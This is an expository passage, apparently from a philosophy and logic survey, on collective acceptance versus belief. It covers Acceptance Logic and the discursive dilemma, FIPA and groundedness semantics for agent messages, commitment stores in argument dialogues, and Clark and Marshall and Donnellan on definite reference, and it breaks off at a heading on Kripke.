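The formula ¬A_{I:x}⊥ ∧ A_{I:x}p means that the agents in I actually accept p as members of x. The starch example needs both conjuncts because the Food Committee is functioning and accepts that there is too much starch. The Library Committee does not accept this, which is written ¬A_{I:Library}p.

### The axioms

Acceptance Logic keeps axiom K from the logic of belief, so agents accept whatever follows from what they accept. It has no counterpart of axiom D, because it uses the formula A_{I:x}⊥. In the other axioms, listed below, J is any non-empty subset of I, and the contexts x and y may be the same.

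| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection | A_{I:x}p → A_{J:y}A_{I:x}p | If a group accepts p, its subgroups accept in every context that it does |
| Negative introspection | ¬A_{I:x}p → A_{J:y}¬A_{I:x}p | If a group does not accept p, its subgroups accept in every context that it does not |
| Inclusion | (¬A_{I:x}⊥ ∧ A_{I:x}p) → A_{J:x}p | What a functioning group accepts, its subgroups accept in the same context |
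| Unanimity | A_{I:x}((A_{i:x}p for every i in I) → p) | A group accepts that whatever each member accepts is true |

Herzig and Lorini illustrate positive introspection with three people who are both French citizens and Catholics. As citizens they accept that the President is the supreme authority, and as Catholics they accept that the Pope is. It follows that any two of them, as Catholics, accept that all three, as citizens, accept the President's supreme authority, but they need not accept that authority as Catholics. Similarly, by negative introspection in the starch example, the Food Committee accepts that its members, as the Library Committee, do not accept that there is too much starch.

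Under the inclusion axiom, if two players of the board game Clue accept together that Mrs Red is the killer, each of them accepts it as a player. The axiom applies only when the larger group is functioning. If it also applied to groups that were not functioning, no committee of a parliament could function while the parliament was out of session.

Under the unanimity principle, a group accepts something if all its members recognise that each of them accepts it. The principle does not require that a group accept only what every member accepts. In Herzig and Lorini's model of a three-member parliament, members 1 and 2 accept going to war, both individually and as a pair, while member 3 accepts not going to war. The three together accept neither position. If member 3 also came to accept war, and all three recognised that each of them accepted it, then by unanimity the three would accept it as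 a group.

Each axiom corresponds to a condition on the relations. For introspection, if J allows for v at w, then I must allow for the same worlds at v as at w. For inclusion, if I allows for any worlds at w, it must allow for every world that J allows for at w. For unanimity, if the group allows for v at any world, then at least one member, acting alone, must allow for v at v.

The 2009 system also had a *monotonicity* axiom, under which every part of a functioning group is itself functioning. Later versions dropped it. A football team is a counterexample, because eleven players can make up a team but ten of them do not. Herzig and Lorini give a similar counterexample to the idea that two functioning groups always combine into a larger one. Two people may recognise each other as the owners of a property, and two others may do the same, without all four recognising one another as its owners.

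### A committee that contradicts itself

Many groups decide by majority rather than unanimously. Herzig and Lorini describe a three-member committee that must decide whether to admit a student to a doctoral programme in logic. A student may enter if and only if they are good at both mathematics and written English. Member 1 thinks the applicant is good at both, member 2 only at mathematics and member 3 only at English. The committee votes on each criterion and on admission.

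To shorten the formulas, let A stand for the three members acting together as the committee, and let A_1, A_2 and A_3 stand for each member acting alone in that role. The majority principle for any two different members i and j is:

A((A_i p ∧ A_j p) → p)

Here p can be "math", "Eng", "adm" (the student may enter) or the negation of any of these. The contradiction then follows in thirteen lines.

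| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬A⊥ | The three are functioning as the committee |
| 2 | A(adm ↔ (math ∧ Eng)) | They accept the admission rule |
| 3 | A A_1(math ∧ Eng) | Member 1 declares a view |
| 4 | A A_2(math ∧ ¬Eng) | Member 2 declares a view |
| 5 | A A_3(¬math ∧ Eng) | Member 3 declares a view |
| 6 | A math | Lines 3 and 4, by the majority of 1 and 2 |
| 7 | A Eng | Lines 3 and 5, by the majority of 1 and 3 |
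| 8 | A adm | Lines 2, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | A A_2(adm ↔ (math ∧ Eng)), and the same for A_3 | Lines 1 and 2, by introspection and inclusion |
| 10 | A A_2 ¬adm | Lines 4 and 9 |
| 11 | A A_3 ¬adm | Lines 5 and 9 |
| 12 | A ¬adm | Lines 10 and 11, by the majority of 2 and 3 |
| 13 | A⊥ | Lines 8 and 12, which contradicts line 1 |

Line 9 is the least obvious. By introspection, the committee accepts that it is functioning and that it accepts the admission rule. By inclusion, each member then accepts the rule, and the committee accepts that they do. Without this line, members 2 and 3 would have views about mathematics and English but not about whether the student may enter.

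Social choice theorists call this the *discursive dilemma* or the *doctrinal paradox*. Each member is consistent and the committee's procedure looks fair, but the committee ends up accepting both that the student may enter and that the student may not.

Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, discuss two proposals by Herzig and colleagues for keeping the committee consistent. In the first, the members announce their views on the criteria and the rule, and the model updates what the committee accepts after each announcement. The committee can then stay consistent, but Hakli and Negri think this is only because the model keeps worlds that the committee has already ruled out. The second proposal applies the majority principle to what the members believe. The committee accepts the admission rule, but the members must not believe it, or they would also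 believe the conclusions that make the committee inconsistent. Hakli and Negri find it implausible that the members would not believe their own rule.

Hakli and Negri propose applying the majority principle only to the propositions that the group has decided to vote on. The student then gets in if the committee votes on the criteria, but not if it votes on admission. The choice of procedure therefore decides the result, and Hakli and Negri say no logical analysis can prevent this.

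Voting only on the criteria does not remove the inconsistency if the inclusion axiom applies. Member 2 voted that the applicant is not good at English, but the committee accepted that the applicant is, so by inclusion member 2 accepts this too. Member 2 therefore accepts a contradiction, which in this logic means not functioning as a member. The same happens to member 3 over mathematics. Agents who are not functioning as members count as accepting everything, so members 2 and 3 form a majority for any proposition put to a vote, including the proposition that the applicant is bad at mathematics, which contradicts what the committee has already accepted.

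Hakli and Negri trace problems of this kind to an ambiguity in "accept". When members vote, "member 2 accepts p" means that member 2 favours p as the group's view. After the vote, it means that member 2 goes along with p as the group's view. Unanimity and majority principles describe how a group forms a view, while inclusion describes what follows once it has one. Hakli and Negri suggest that a logician should either model only one of these stages or separate them, using different contexts or a logic in which views can change over time. With votes in a "ballot" context and results in a "committee" context, member 2 can vote against the applicant's English in the first and accept it in the second.

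### What members believe about what they accept

Members of the Ruritanian party both accept and believe things, so describing them fully takes both operators. An early version of Acceptance Logic did without a separate one for belief. As Adam and colleagues explain, it treated i's belief that p as what i accepts alone in a special "private context". That makes belief a kind of acceptance, as it is for Stalnaker. Herzig and Lorini instead add the operator B_i, with the KD45 axioms, and connect it to acceptance by two principles that apply to every i in I:

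A_{I:x}p → B_i A_{I:x}p

¬A_{I:x}p → B_i ¬A_{I:x}p

Members thus know what their group accepts and what it does not. Applying the principles repeatedly shows that each member also believes that every other member believes this, and so on without end. It is therefore common belief among the members that the group accepts a given proposition, even when the proposition itself is not common belief.

Let p be "the capitalist countries will soon perish". In the party's case, A_{I:Party}p holds, but B_i p holds for no member i. A model with two worlds shows that this is consistent. Let p be false at w and true at v. From either world, every member's belief relation leads only to w, and the party's acceptance relations all lead only to v. At w, each member then believes that p is false, the party accepts p, and each member believes that the party accepts p. In this model it is even common belief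 that nobody believes p, but the logic also allows a party in which each member thinks all the others believe p.

The lawyer's case is just as easy to describe:

B_i A_{i:court} innocent ∧ B_i ¬innocent

The lawyer believes that the client is guilty and also believes that, in court, they accept the client's innocence. This would be impossible if the formula B_i(A_{i:x}p → p) were valid, because everyone would then believe that whatever they accepted in a role was true. By axiom K, the lawyer would believe that the client was innocent, which axiom D rules out for someone who believes the client guilty.

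The corresponding formula for belief, B_i(B_i p → p), is a theorem of KD45, but only half of its proof carries over to acceptance. If the lawyer does not accept p in court, they believe that they do not, and so they trivially believe "if I accept p in court, then p". If the lawyer does accept p, they believe that they accept it, but it does not follow that they believe p, so the proof fails in this case.

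Within a role, acceptance is much more like belief. A_{I:x}(A_{I:x}p → p) is a theorem, so the lawyer in court accepts that whatever they accept there is true. This fits how lawyers talk, since a lawyer who told the jury that some of the defence's premises might be false would be stepping out of the role. Engel contrasts belief, which aims at truth, with acceptance, which need not, but this contrast appears only when the lawyer considers the role from outside.

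Members' beliefs can also help determine what they accept. Herzig and Lorini imagine members of the World Health Organization who accept that, if each of them believes swine flu should count as a pandemic, then it is one. If they also accept that each of them believes this, it follows that they accept that swine flu is a pandemic.

Shared beliefs can't always become shared acceptances. In an example from Jean Piaget, two children ride a broom and accept, for the game, that it is a horse. They also accept that neither of them believes it is. If shared beliefs always became shared acceptances, the children would have to accept that the broom is not a horse, which would end the game.

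### Leaving and rejoining

A group may change what it accepts when its members learn something. In *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (2009), Herzig, de Lima and Lorini extend the logic with announcements made within a context. Announcing q in context x removes every world where q is false from the worlds that agents allow for in x. Suppose the Ruritanian party accepts that capitalism will perish but has no view about when. If the party congress announces that capitalism will perish within ten years, the members stop allowing for worlds in which it takes longer.

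Suppose the congress instead announces that capitalism will survive. Until now the members have allowed only for worlds in which it perishes, so the announcement removes all those worlds. A_{I:Party}⊥ then becomes true, and the members no longer function as members of the party.

A similar announcement causes more trouble in a logic of belief. An agent who believes that p is false and hears a public announcement of p ends up believing everything, so Herzig and Lorini have to give up axiom D when they add announcements to that logic. Acceptance Logic does not have axiom D, and the state with no worlds left can naturally be interpreted as the agents having left the group.

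Agents who have left a group can also rejoin it. *On the Dynamics of Institutional Agreements* (2008), a conference version of the work, discussed an operation for joining a group, which the 2009 article develops as *acceptance shifting*. When agents shift towards q in context x, worlds where q is true become available to them in x. If any such worlds exist, the agents function as members again. The Ruritanians could rejoin their party by coming to accept that capitalism will survive.

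The 2009 article gives *reduction axioms* for both operations. These turn any formula about what holds after an announcement or a shift into an equivalent formula of ordinary Acceptance Logic, so a person or program that can reason in the original logic can also reason about these changes. The account is less good at showing how groups revise their views, because a single contradictory announcement leaves the party with no members. A real party would more likely keep its members and look for a way to reinterpret the doctrine.

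### Searching for proofs and counterexamples

Designers of artificial agents need a way to work out what follows from a group's acceptances. Hakli and Negri provide a *sequent calculus*, a system of rules for building proofs. Each formula in a proof is labelled with the world at which it is true, and other lines record which worlds a group allows for. Each condition on the relations becomes a rule for adding to these records.

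To test a formula, one applies the rules backwards from it. For example, to test whether all three members of the parliament must accept anything that members 1 and 2 accept as a pair, one assumes that the pair accepts p but the three do not. Then p must be false at some world that the three allow for. No rule places that world among those the pair allows for, so no contradiction arises and the search for a proof fails. The worlds introduced during the search form a counterexample. Hakli and Negri prove that this method works in general, so every formula has either a proof or a counterexample.

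*Tableaux for Acceptance Logic* (De Boer, Herzig and colleagues, 2010) gives a procedure for checking whether a formula can be true in some model. A formula is provable exactly when its negation cannot be true in any model, so Hakli and Negri describe this method and their own as mirror images. Hakli and Negri's method also covers *legislators*, members whose agreement settles what the whole group accepts.

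In an informal institution, such as a language, something is a fact if the members accept it. Adam and colleagues give the example of nodding, which means "yes" in France and "no" in Bulgaria. They object that Acceptance Logic covered only informal institutions and could not represent actions. Lorini (2017), in *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions*, describes a later extension to formal institutions, in which a fact holds if the legislators accept it. A legal drinking age can then exist even if most citizens would not accept it.

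### Roles without goals

The formula A_{I:x}p records who accepts p and in what role, but not the goal that accepting it serves. Wray spoke of acceptance because groups adopt views to serve their goals. Suppose the Ruritanian party also runs a trade office, which sells timber to capitalist countries on twenty-year contracts. The party takes the collapse of these countries for granted when writing pamphlets but not when planning its exports.

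As with the host and the juror, separate contexts for propaganda and trade would prevent a contradiction, but they would not help the party decide whether to take the bank's loan. A context in this logic is only a label, and the model does not explain why the party accepts its doctrine in one context but not the other. The model also cannot distinguish a member who repeats the doctrine to keep a job from one who repeats it to hold the party together, though the two might stop repeating it at different times.

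Lorini, Longin and Gaudou, in *Anchoring the Institutional Dimension of Speech Acts in Agents' Attitudes*, present a logic that combines acceptance, goals and action. It can express that an agent accepts p and also has a certain goal. Expressing that the agent accepts p *for* that goal would require something more, such as the two-place formula that Saget and Guyomard attempted.

Acceptance Logic also makes members too well informed, because they know everything their group accepts, and by axiom K a group accepts every consequence of what it accepts. The members of the admissions committee would therefore have had to foresee the paradox before they voted. Even without this idealisation, people often don't know their group's views. Gilbert and Pilchman describe groups whose members are committed in advance to whatever their leader declares, and who may not know what they are committed to.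 If the Ruritanian leader announces a new doctrine on Monday, a farmer in a remote village may first hear of it on Friday. In the logic, the party can accept the doctrine on Monday only if the farmer already believes that the party accepts it, or if the farmer is not in the set of agents who accept it.

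## Belief, commitment and acceptance in agent languages and argument dialogues

Software agents often must reach a shared view by exchanging messages, sometimes with programs written by a rival company. In a fruit market, for example, a supermarket's buying agent might ask several orchards' selling agents for prices. If an orchard's agent sends the message "the plums are ripe", the supermarket has to know what it may conclude from it. Designers have defined the meaning of such messages by the sender's beliefs, by what the sender becomes answerable for, and by what the members of the market accept.

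### What "inform" requires of the sender

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a standard library of message types. In it, FIPA (2002) defines "inform" as follows, where i is the sender, j the receiver, φ the proposition sent, and ∨ means "or":

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Intended effect: B_j φ

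Bif_j φ means that j either believes φ or believes its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j thinks one of them probable. So an orchard may inform a supermarket that its plums are ripe only if the orchard believes they are and does not believe that the supermarket already has an opinion on the matter. The orchard's aim is for the supermarket to believe that the plums are ripe. Whether the supermarket does so depends on how far it trusts the orchard, but it can conclude from the message that the orchard believes they are ripe.

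FIPA defines many other message types in terms of "inform". To agree to a request, an agent informs the requester that it intends to do the action once some condition holds. To accept a proposal, an agent informs the proposer that it intends the proposer to act. Any difficulty with "inform" therefore affects these messages too.

The main difficulty is that nobody outside the orchard can check what its agent believes. The supermarket sees the message but not the program, and the program may contain nothing that its designer would call a belief. Walton adds in *A dialogue model of belief* that a clever enough designer can build an agent that passes any test of its internal states. FIPA requires designers who use a message type to follow its definition, but a buyer who suspects a breach cannot prove it.

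The definition also assumes that the agent is sincere. FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves such cases outside the standard, although they are common in markets. When a person lies, the lie is still an assertion. But if an orchard's agent sends "the plums are ripe" while its database lists them as green, it has not met the conditions for informing anyone, and the standard doesn't define what it has done instead.

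Even honest agents can fail to meet the second half of the precondition. To close a deal, a buyer may want to repeat, "So the price is 8 a box." It cannot do this with "inform", because it believes the seller already knows the price.

### Commitments on a public record

Singh (1999) argued that defining messages by agents' beliefs is unsuitable for most multi-agent systems, because there is no uniform way to determine what agents of different designs believe and intend. Singh instead defined messages by *social commitments* between agents, expressed in temporal logic. If an orchard promises 50 boxes by Friday, anyone who has the messages and the delivery notes can check on Saturday whether it kept its commitment. Colombetti and Verdicchio (2002) likewise concluded that designers should model speech acts by their social effects.

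Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe had already used commitments to analyse debates, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguish asserting a claim, which commits a speaker to defending it if challenged, from conceding it, which only commits the speaker to letting the other side use it.

Commitments are easier to check than beliefs, but they are a poor guide to what an agent will do. Suppose an orchard has promised its plums to a supermarket at 8 a box, and another buyer offers 12. The supermarket can tell that selling to the other buyer would break the commitment. To predict whether the orchard will break it, the supermarket has to estimate what the orchard believes about the penalty for doing so and how much it wants the extra money.

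*Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006) describes a choice between two incomplete approaches. Mentalist models, which use beliefs and intentions, predict behaviour well but need strong assumptions about the agents' minds. Commitment models avoid those assumptions, but they still need private attitudes to describe how an agent deliberates, and they do not explain how these attitudes relate to the commitments.

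### What a group has publicly established

Gaudou and colleagues add an operator to BDI logic to represent what is public. The formula G_I A means that A is *grounded* for the group I: the members have publicly expressed A and treat it as established among them. Its truth condition has the same form as the one for belief:

G_I A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world compatible with everything grounded for I at w.

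What is grounded for a group can be thought of as its record. The record is always consistent, and every subgroup knows what is and is not on it. When the group has only one member, i, G_i A ("A is grounded for i") just means that i believes A.

For larger groups, G_I A does not imply G_i A. A proposition can be on the group's record even though a member privately thinks it false, which common belief does not allow. Gaudou and colleagues give an example with three agents. Agent 0 believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in private that 2 is not, and agent 1 publicly agrees. Agent 2 then joins them. Agent 0 now tells both that 2 is smart, and both agree. The result is:

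G_0 smart ∧ G_{0,1} ¬smart ∧ G_{0,1,2} smart

This is consistent because the three records belong to different groups.

For any proposition A that is not about the members' own attitudes, the axioms imply that A is on the group's record (G_I A) if and only if it is on the record that each member i believes A (G_I G_i A for every i). The restriction leaves each agent free to correct what others say about its own beliefs.

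This makes groundedness narrower than acceptance. The business partner who agreed to value a van at £8,000 could say openly that she still thinks it is worth £6,000 and keep using the higher figure. In this logic, the higher figure could not be grounded, because the record would have to show that she believed both. Her agreement would not count as a concession either, since Gaudou and colleagues define conceding A, in Walton and Krabbe's sense, as having it on the record that one does not believe A to be false. Groundedness allows hidden disagreement but not open disagreement, so it is better understood as displayed belief than as acceptance.

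### Informing and requesting without reading minds

In the new definition of "inform", agent i addresses a group J while a larger group K, which includes them all, pays attention. Agent i can inform J that A only if:

¬G_K G_i A ∧ ¬G_K G_J A ∧ ¬G_K ¬G_J A ∧ ¬G_K ¬G_i A

The first two conditions prevent redundancy: K's record must not already show that i believes A, or that J does. The third is that J has not publicly rejected A, since i would then be trying to convince J rather than inform it. The fourth is that i has not publicly denied believing A. If all four hold, the effect of the message is:

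G_K G_i A ∧ G_K Int_i G_J A ∧ G_K G_i ¬G_J A

It is now on the record that i believes A, that i intends J to believe it, and that i thinks J does not believe it yet. None of this requires i to be sincere. The others may privately think that i is lying, but they cannot deny that i has expressed the belief. Since all the conditions are about the record, anyone who has seen all the messages can check them.

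The definition also explains why even a liar avoids saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Whatever the speaker actually believes, the sentence would put on record both that the speaker believes it is raining and that the speaker does not, and the record cannot contain a contradiction.

"Request" works similarly. Agent i can ask J to bring about A if the record does not show that i or anyone in J already intends A, that i does not want A, or that everyone in J has already declined. After the request, the record shows that i intends A and believes nobody in J has chosen it so far.

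For Gaudou and colleagues, a request establishes only what the speaker wants and creates no duty to comply. In commitment theories, by contrast, a person asked to pass the salt at dinner typically has a conditional commitment to do so, which becomes unconditional if they say yes.

They also prove that no agent can inform a group that something is established in that group. If it is already established, the message is redundant. If it is not, the record shows that it is not, and therefore that the speaker does not believe it is. A seller therefore cannot create an agreement by announcing one. But the ban on redundant messages still prevents a buyer from informing a seller of a price they have already settled, so the new definition is no better than FIPA's on this point.

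Groundedness restores some ability to predict what agents will do. In one of Walton and Krabbe's debating games, Gaudou and colleagues show that after one player asserts p, a hearer who has not yet conceded or challenged p will do one or the other. This result holds for agents that follow the rules of the game, but it would not predict whether an orchard will break its promise for 12 a box.

*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* extends this approach to FIPA's language, aiming to make its definitions fully verifiable.

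### Buying fifty boxes of plums

In the Contract Net protocol, a manager invites bids for a task, the participants bid or refuse, and the manager awards the contract. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) uses the protocol as a case study and calls FIPA's definitions "complicated and contentious".

FIPA illustrates its call for proposals with an order for 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10. Suppose a supermarket sends this call to two orchards, North and South. Neither orchard sees the other's messages, so the supermarket shares a separate record with each. The refusal row comes from Gaudou and colleagues, and the other rows apply their method to FIPA's message types.

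| Message | What it adds to the record of the two agents involved |
|---|---|
| The supermarket asks each orchard for its price | The supermarket does not know at what price below 10 the orchard would sell |
| North refuses | North does not intend to sell, and wants the supermarket to know this |
| South proposes 8 a box | South will intend to deliver at 8 if the supermarket wants it to |
| The supermarket accepts South's proposal | The supermarket intends South to deliver at 8 |
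| South reports that it has delivered | South believes that it has delivered |

North can refuse only if the supermarket's wish for North to sell is on the record and North has not yet made its own intention public. The printed formula for the effect of refusing seems to be missing a negation sign, since it would put North on record as intending to sell.

Because the records are separate, the supermarket can bluff. It could tell South that North has offered to sell at 7, and its record with South would then list this as the supermarket's belief. South cannot tell that it is false. But an auditor with access to both records would see that North refused, and could show, without examining the supermarket's program, that the supermarket had expressed incompatible beliefs.

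If South never delivers, the record shows that it expressed an intention to deliver, but not that it owes the supermarket anything. To create that obligation, the market needs a rule that an accepted proposal is binding.

### Messages that count as promises

In later work from the same group, Lorini and colleagues supply such rules. They treat speech acts as *institutional actions*. Sending a string of characters is a physical action that counts as a promise only under a *constitutive rule* connecting the utterance with the act of promising. In an informal institution, such rules depend on what the members accept as members, in the sense of Acceptance Logic. Obligations and social commitments also depend on the members' acceptances.

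The members of the fruit market might accept, for example, that a seller whose proposal has been accepted has promised to deliver. South then has an obligation even if its agent never intended to deliver and everyone suspected this. Unlike groundedness, this account can also handle open disagreement, as in the van case.

However, it raises a new verification problem. An outsider has to know what the members accept in order to know what a message counts as, and acceptances are no easier to observe than beliefs. A market with a published rulebook largely avoids this problem, but an informal market does not.

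*Unifying the intentional and institutional semantics of speech acts* combines the mentalist and institutional approaches in one logic. It relaxes the FIPA constraints that critics had objected to and covers all of Searle's categories of speech act except expressives, such as thanks and apologies. Its designers implemented it as an extension to JADE, a platform for developing agents, and used it in automated exchanges between businesses.

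### Commitment stores

Philosophers of argument turned from beliefs to public commitments long before the designers of agent languages did. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin considered requiring the premises of a good argument to be known or believed. He chose "accepted" instead because he thought "believed" was too psychological a word. Each of his arguers has a *commitment store*, a running list of the statements they have committed themselves to. Hamblin called it "a kind of persona of beliefs", and it need not match what the arguer really believes.

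Walton describes a simple game of this kind. Whatever players state goes into their stores, and they can usually take it out again by saying "no commitment". But if one player shows that a statement follows directly from the other's commitments, it goes into the other's store too, and the other cannot withdraw it. The first player to show that their own thesis follows from the other's commitments wins.

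Suppose South says that frost has damaged its crop, and the supermarket wants to show that the harvest is normal. The supermarket asks whether South filled all its orders last week, and South says yes. It then asks whether an orchard that fills all its orders must have had a normal harvest, and South carelessly says yes again. These answers commit South to the claim that its harvest was normal, and the supermarket wins the argument by pointing this out. South may still believe, correctly, that the frost ruined many of its plums and that it filled its orders with last year's plums from cold storage.

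### Inferring beliefs from commitments

Walton thinks that a theory of argument still needs beliefs. Persuading people in real life seems to require changing what they believe, and nobody can explain lying by commitments alone. In a more complex version of the game, each player's store also has a hidden side for commitments the player has never stated. If a player denies holding one of these, it immediately moves to the public side. To apply that rule, a referee would have to know what was on the hidden side, which is the difficulty commitments were meant to avoid.

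For real dialogues, Walton therefore proposes a pattern of inference from what people say and do. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- Agent a is committed to A in a dialogue.
- Agent a does not easily retract A under critical questioning.
- Agent a uses A as a premise in practical reasoning and argument.
- Therefore, a believes A, more or less strongly.

The inference is *defeasible*, meaning that further information can overturn it. Walton lists questions for testing it, including whether *a* can give evidence for *A*, whether *A* fits *a*'s other commitments, and whether something else explains them.

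The defence lawyer meets all three conditions. She is committed to her client's innocence, won't retract it under pressure, and bases her whole strategy on it. An agent would wrongly conclude that she believes it unless it also asked about other explanations, and answering that question requires knowing what defence lawyers do. An agent that has only the messages from one dialogue may not know enough. The inference is safer when the commitment is against the speaker's interests. If South keeps saying its plums are damaged even though this is losing it the sale, it probably believes they are.

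### Arguments for believing and arguments for accepting

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Revising Beliefs Through Arguments*, studied arguments as attempts to change another agent's beliefs. In their model, an agent stores many pieces of information, or *data*, and believes only those that pass a test. The test can vary between agents, and for wishful thinkers it depends partly on how much they would like the datum to be true. For a realist, it depends only on credibility, which other data can raise or lower. One of their sample formulas is:

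credibility = (1 − the product of (1 − c) over all supporting data) × (the product of (1 − c) over all conflicting data)

Here c is the credibility of each supporting or conflicting datum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose South says that frost destroyed 40 per cent of its crop. The supermarket gives South's word a credibility of 0.4 and a supporting weather report 0.7, which together yield 1 − (0.6 × 0.3), or 0.82. But North denies that the frost did such damage, and the supermarket gives this denial a credibility of 0.5. The credibility of South's claim falls to 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41. If the supermarket believes only claims with a credibility above 0.5, it does not believe South's.

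More evidence of frost would not help South, because the result cannot exceed 0.5 while North's statement keeps its credibility. South has to discredit North instead. If it reduces the credibility of North's statement to 0.2, its own claim rises to 0.82 × 0.8, or about 0.66, and the supermarket believes it.

South might not need the supermarket to believe anything, though. *Acceptance, Epistemic Concepts, And Argumentation Theory* (2010) reports that Paglieri and Castelfranchi argued in 2007 that belief and acceptance have different functions. An argument can therefore aim at either. Pinto (2002) notes in *Reasons* that accepting a proposition in a public discussion can mean only tolerating its use by others.

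Suppose that South and the supermarket have agreed on a price of 5 a box plus 1 for every 10 per cent of the crop lost to frost. South thinks it lost 40 per cent, which would make the price 9. The supermarket thinks South lost 20 per cent, which would make the price 7. The lorry leaves at noon. South suggests that they take the loss to be 30 per cent and settle on 8.

"But I don't believe it was 30 per cent" would be a bad reply from the supermarket, because South doesn't believe it either and suggested the figure to get the plums onto the lorry in time. A good reply would show that the figure doesn't serve the supermarket's purpose, for example because the supermarket can buy equally good plums elsewhere for 7.

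A week later, South tells its insurer that it lost 30 per cent of its crop, and offers the agreement with the supermarket as proof. The insurer can now reasonably reply, "But I don't believe it was 30 per cent", because it wants to know how much fruit the frost destroyed, and the agreement is no evidence of that. South's earlier point about the lorry was a good reason for the supermarket to accept the figure, but it gives the insurer no reason to believe the figure.

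A plain commitment store would not record why the two parties adopted the figure. After the negotiation, both parties' stores contain "South lost 30 per cent of its crop", just as they would if the two had investigated the damage and agreed on the result. To avoid misleading the insurer, the entry would also have to show that they adopted the figure to set a price.

The philosophers Harvey Siegel and John Biro hold that arguments aim at knowledge, or at least justified belief, and not at acceptance alone. They imagine two people who agree that the most handsome candidate should win an election, discuss politely who that is, and vote accordingly. Siegel and Biro think a theory of argument should count this as irrational, however well the two followed the rules of discussion. *Acceptance, Epistemic Concepts, And Argumentation Theory* replies that a general theory of argument cannot settle such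 substantive questions, and that people also argue about values, which may be neither true nor false.

The size of South's loss is a matter of fact, so the point about values does not apply to it. Siegel and Biro could say that South was really arguing that using 30 per cent would benefit both sides, and that it gave good reasons to believe this. That is a fair account of South's reasons, but the agents cannot calculate a price from the belief that a figure would be useful. They have to put the figure itself into the formula, and neither believes it is correct.

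## Referring to things by descriptions one believes false

South and the supermarket knowingly put a wrong figure into a price formula, and the formula still gave them a price. Similarly, a description can be useful even when it is false. A guest at a party who asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" may get a useful answer even if the man's glass contains water. Explaining this requires working out what a speaker and a hearer must know, or believe, about the words they use.

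### What Ann has to know

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, imagine a cinema called the Roxy that shows a different Marx Brothers film each night. Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business* and wants to be sure he will think of the right film.

Knowing which film is on isn't enough. Suppose she and Bob read in the morning paper that it was *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann has seen the correction in the late edition. Bob will then think of the wrong film, so Ann also needs to know that he knows about the change. In the next version he does know. He has circled the correction in red, and Ann has found the circle, but he has no idea that she has seen it. He will therefore expect her to mean *A Day at the Races*. If t is "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" and R is *Monkey Business*, Ann's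 list of conditions begins:

1. Ann knows that t is R.
2. Ann knows that Bob knows that t is R.
3. Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows that t is R.
4. Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows that he knows that t is R.

Clark and Marshall show that the first three are not enough with a case in which Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then watches, unseen, as Bob finds her mark. Bob now knows that she knows the right film, but he thinks she still believes he is misinformed. Clark and Marshall show how to build such a case at every level, and conclude that successful reference requires *mutual knowledge*, which has the same endless structure as common belief.

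The later cases are less convincing than the early ones. In the blue-pencil version, many people in Bob's place would guess *Monkey Business*, since Bob knows that he and Ann both know what is really showing. But Ann can't be certain that he will, as Clark and Marshall require.

The mutual knowledge need not exist before Ann speaks. She can tell Bob that the fourth root of 81 is the number of sisters she has, as long as he can work out that it is three. Clark and Marshall conclude that the speaker must have good reason to believe that the listener can readily infer, on this occasion, mutual knowledge of exactly which thing she means. The thing must also fit the description.

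Nobody could check an endless list of conditions before each noun phrase. Clark and Marshall cite a study in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could handle thoughts as complicated as condition two, and fewer than a third could handle condition three. Yet children of six to eight seem to use "the" properly much of the time. Clark and Marshall think people look for a single piece of evidence that supports the whole list, as Lewis had suggested. If Ann and Bob read the correction together, Ann only needs to remember that they did.

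On this account Ann knows that her description fits. But Clark and Marshall say in a note that they use "know" for simplicity, and that "believe" or certain other terms would work as well in their argument. Their cases show only that Ann and Bob have to settle on the same film. For example, if both had read the morning paper and neither had seen the correction, Ann could ask about *A Day at the Races* in the same words and Bob would understand her, even though her description fitted a different film.

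### The martini drinker and the usurper

Fifteen years earlier, Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, had argued that a speaker can refer to someone with a description that fits no one. A guest who asks about the man drinking a martini has a particular man in mind and uses the description to direct attention to him. If the man is drinking water, the guest has still asked about him, and someone can still answer. Donnellan calls this the *referential* use. The chairman of the local Teetotalers Union makes *attributive* use of the description if he asks the same question after hearing that somebody is drinking a martini at the annual party. He has nobody particular in mind, so if the report is false, his question has no straightforward answer.

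Hearers don't have to believe the description either. Suppose Jones is on trial for murdering Smith and behaves oddly in the dock, and someone remarks that Smith's murderer is insane. A hearer who thinks Jones innocent will still know that the remark is about Jones.

In the cases so far, the speaker, at least, believes that the description fits. Donnellan says that hearers normally presume this, because people who want to be understood try to describe things correctly. But he also gives cases in which the speaker doesn't believe it. A visitor to a court thinks the man on the throne is a usurper, and asks his loyal followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" The visitor has referred to the man without believing that he is the king. Donnellan thinks the reference may still succeed if the followers are cynics who know that he isn't the king, and even if neither the visitor nor the followers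 think that anyone is the king and each side knows this about the other. He allows that such cases may depend on the more normal use.

A speaker can use a false description successfully only within limits. Donnellan describes a speaker who sees a figure in the distance and asks whether the man carrying a walking stick is the professor of history. If the stick is really an umbrella, the question is still a good one. If the figure is a rock, the speaker has referred to the rock, but the question makes little sense. If the figure is only a trick of the light, the speaker has probably referred to nothing.

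Clark and Marshall concede, also in a note, that the martini question will generally succeed, and they refer readers to Perrault and Cohen's *It's for your own good* (1981) for the complications. So a description can pick out something it doesn't fit. Their requirement of coordination still stands, however, and the courtiers seem to meet it. The courtiers mutually know that people at court call this man "the king", and this true belief about how people talk lets them use a description they all believe is false of him.

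### Kripke's reply

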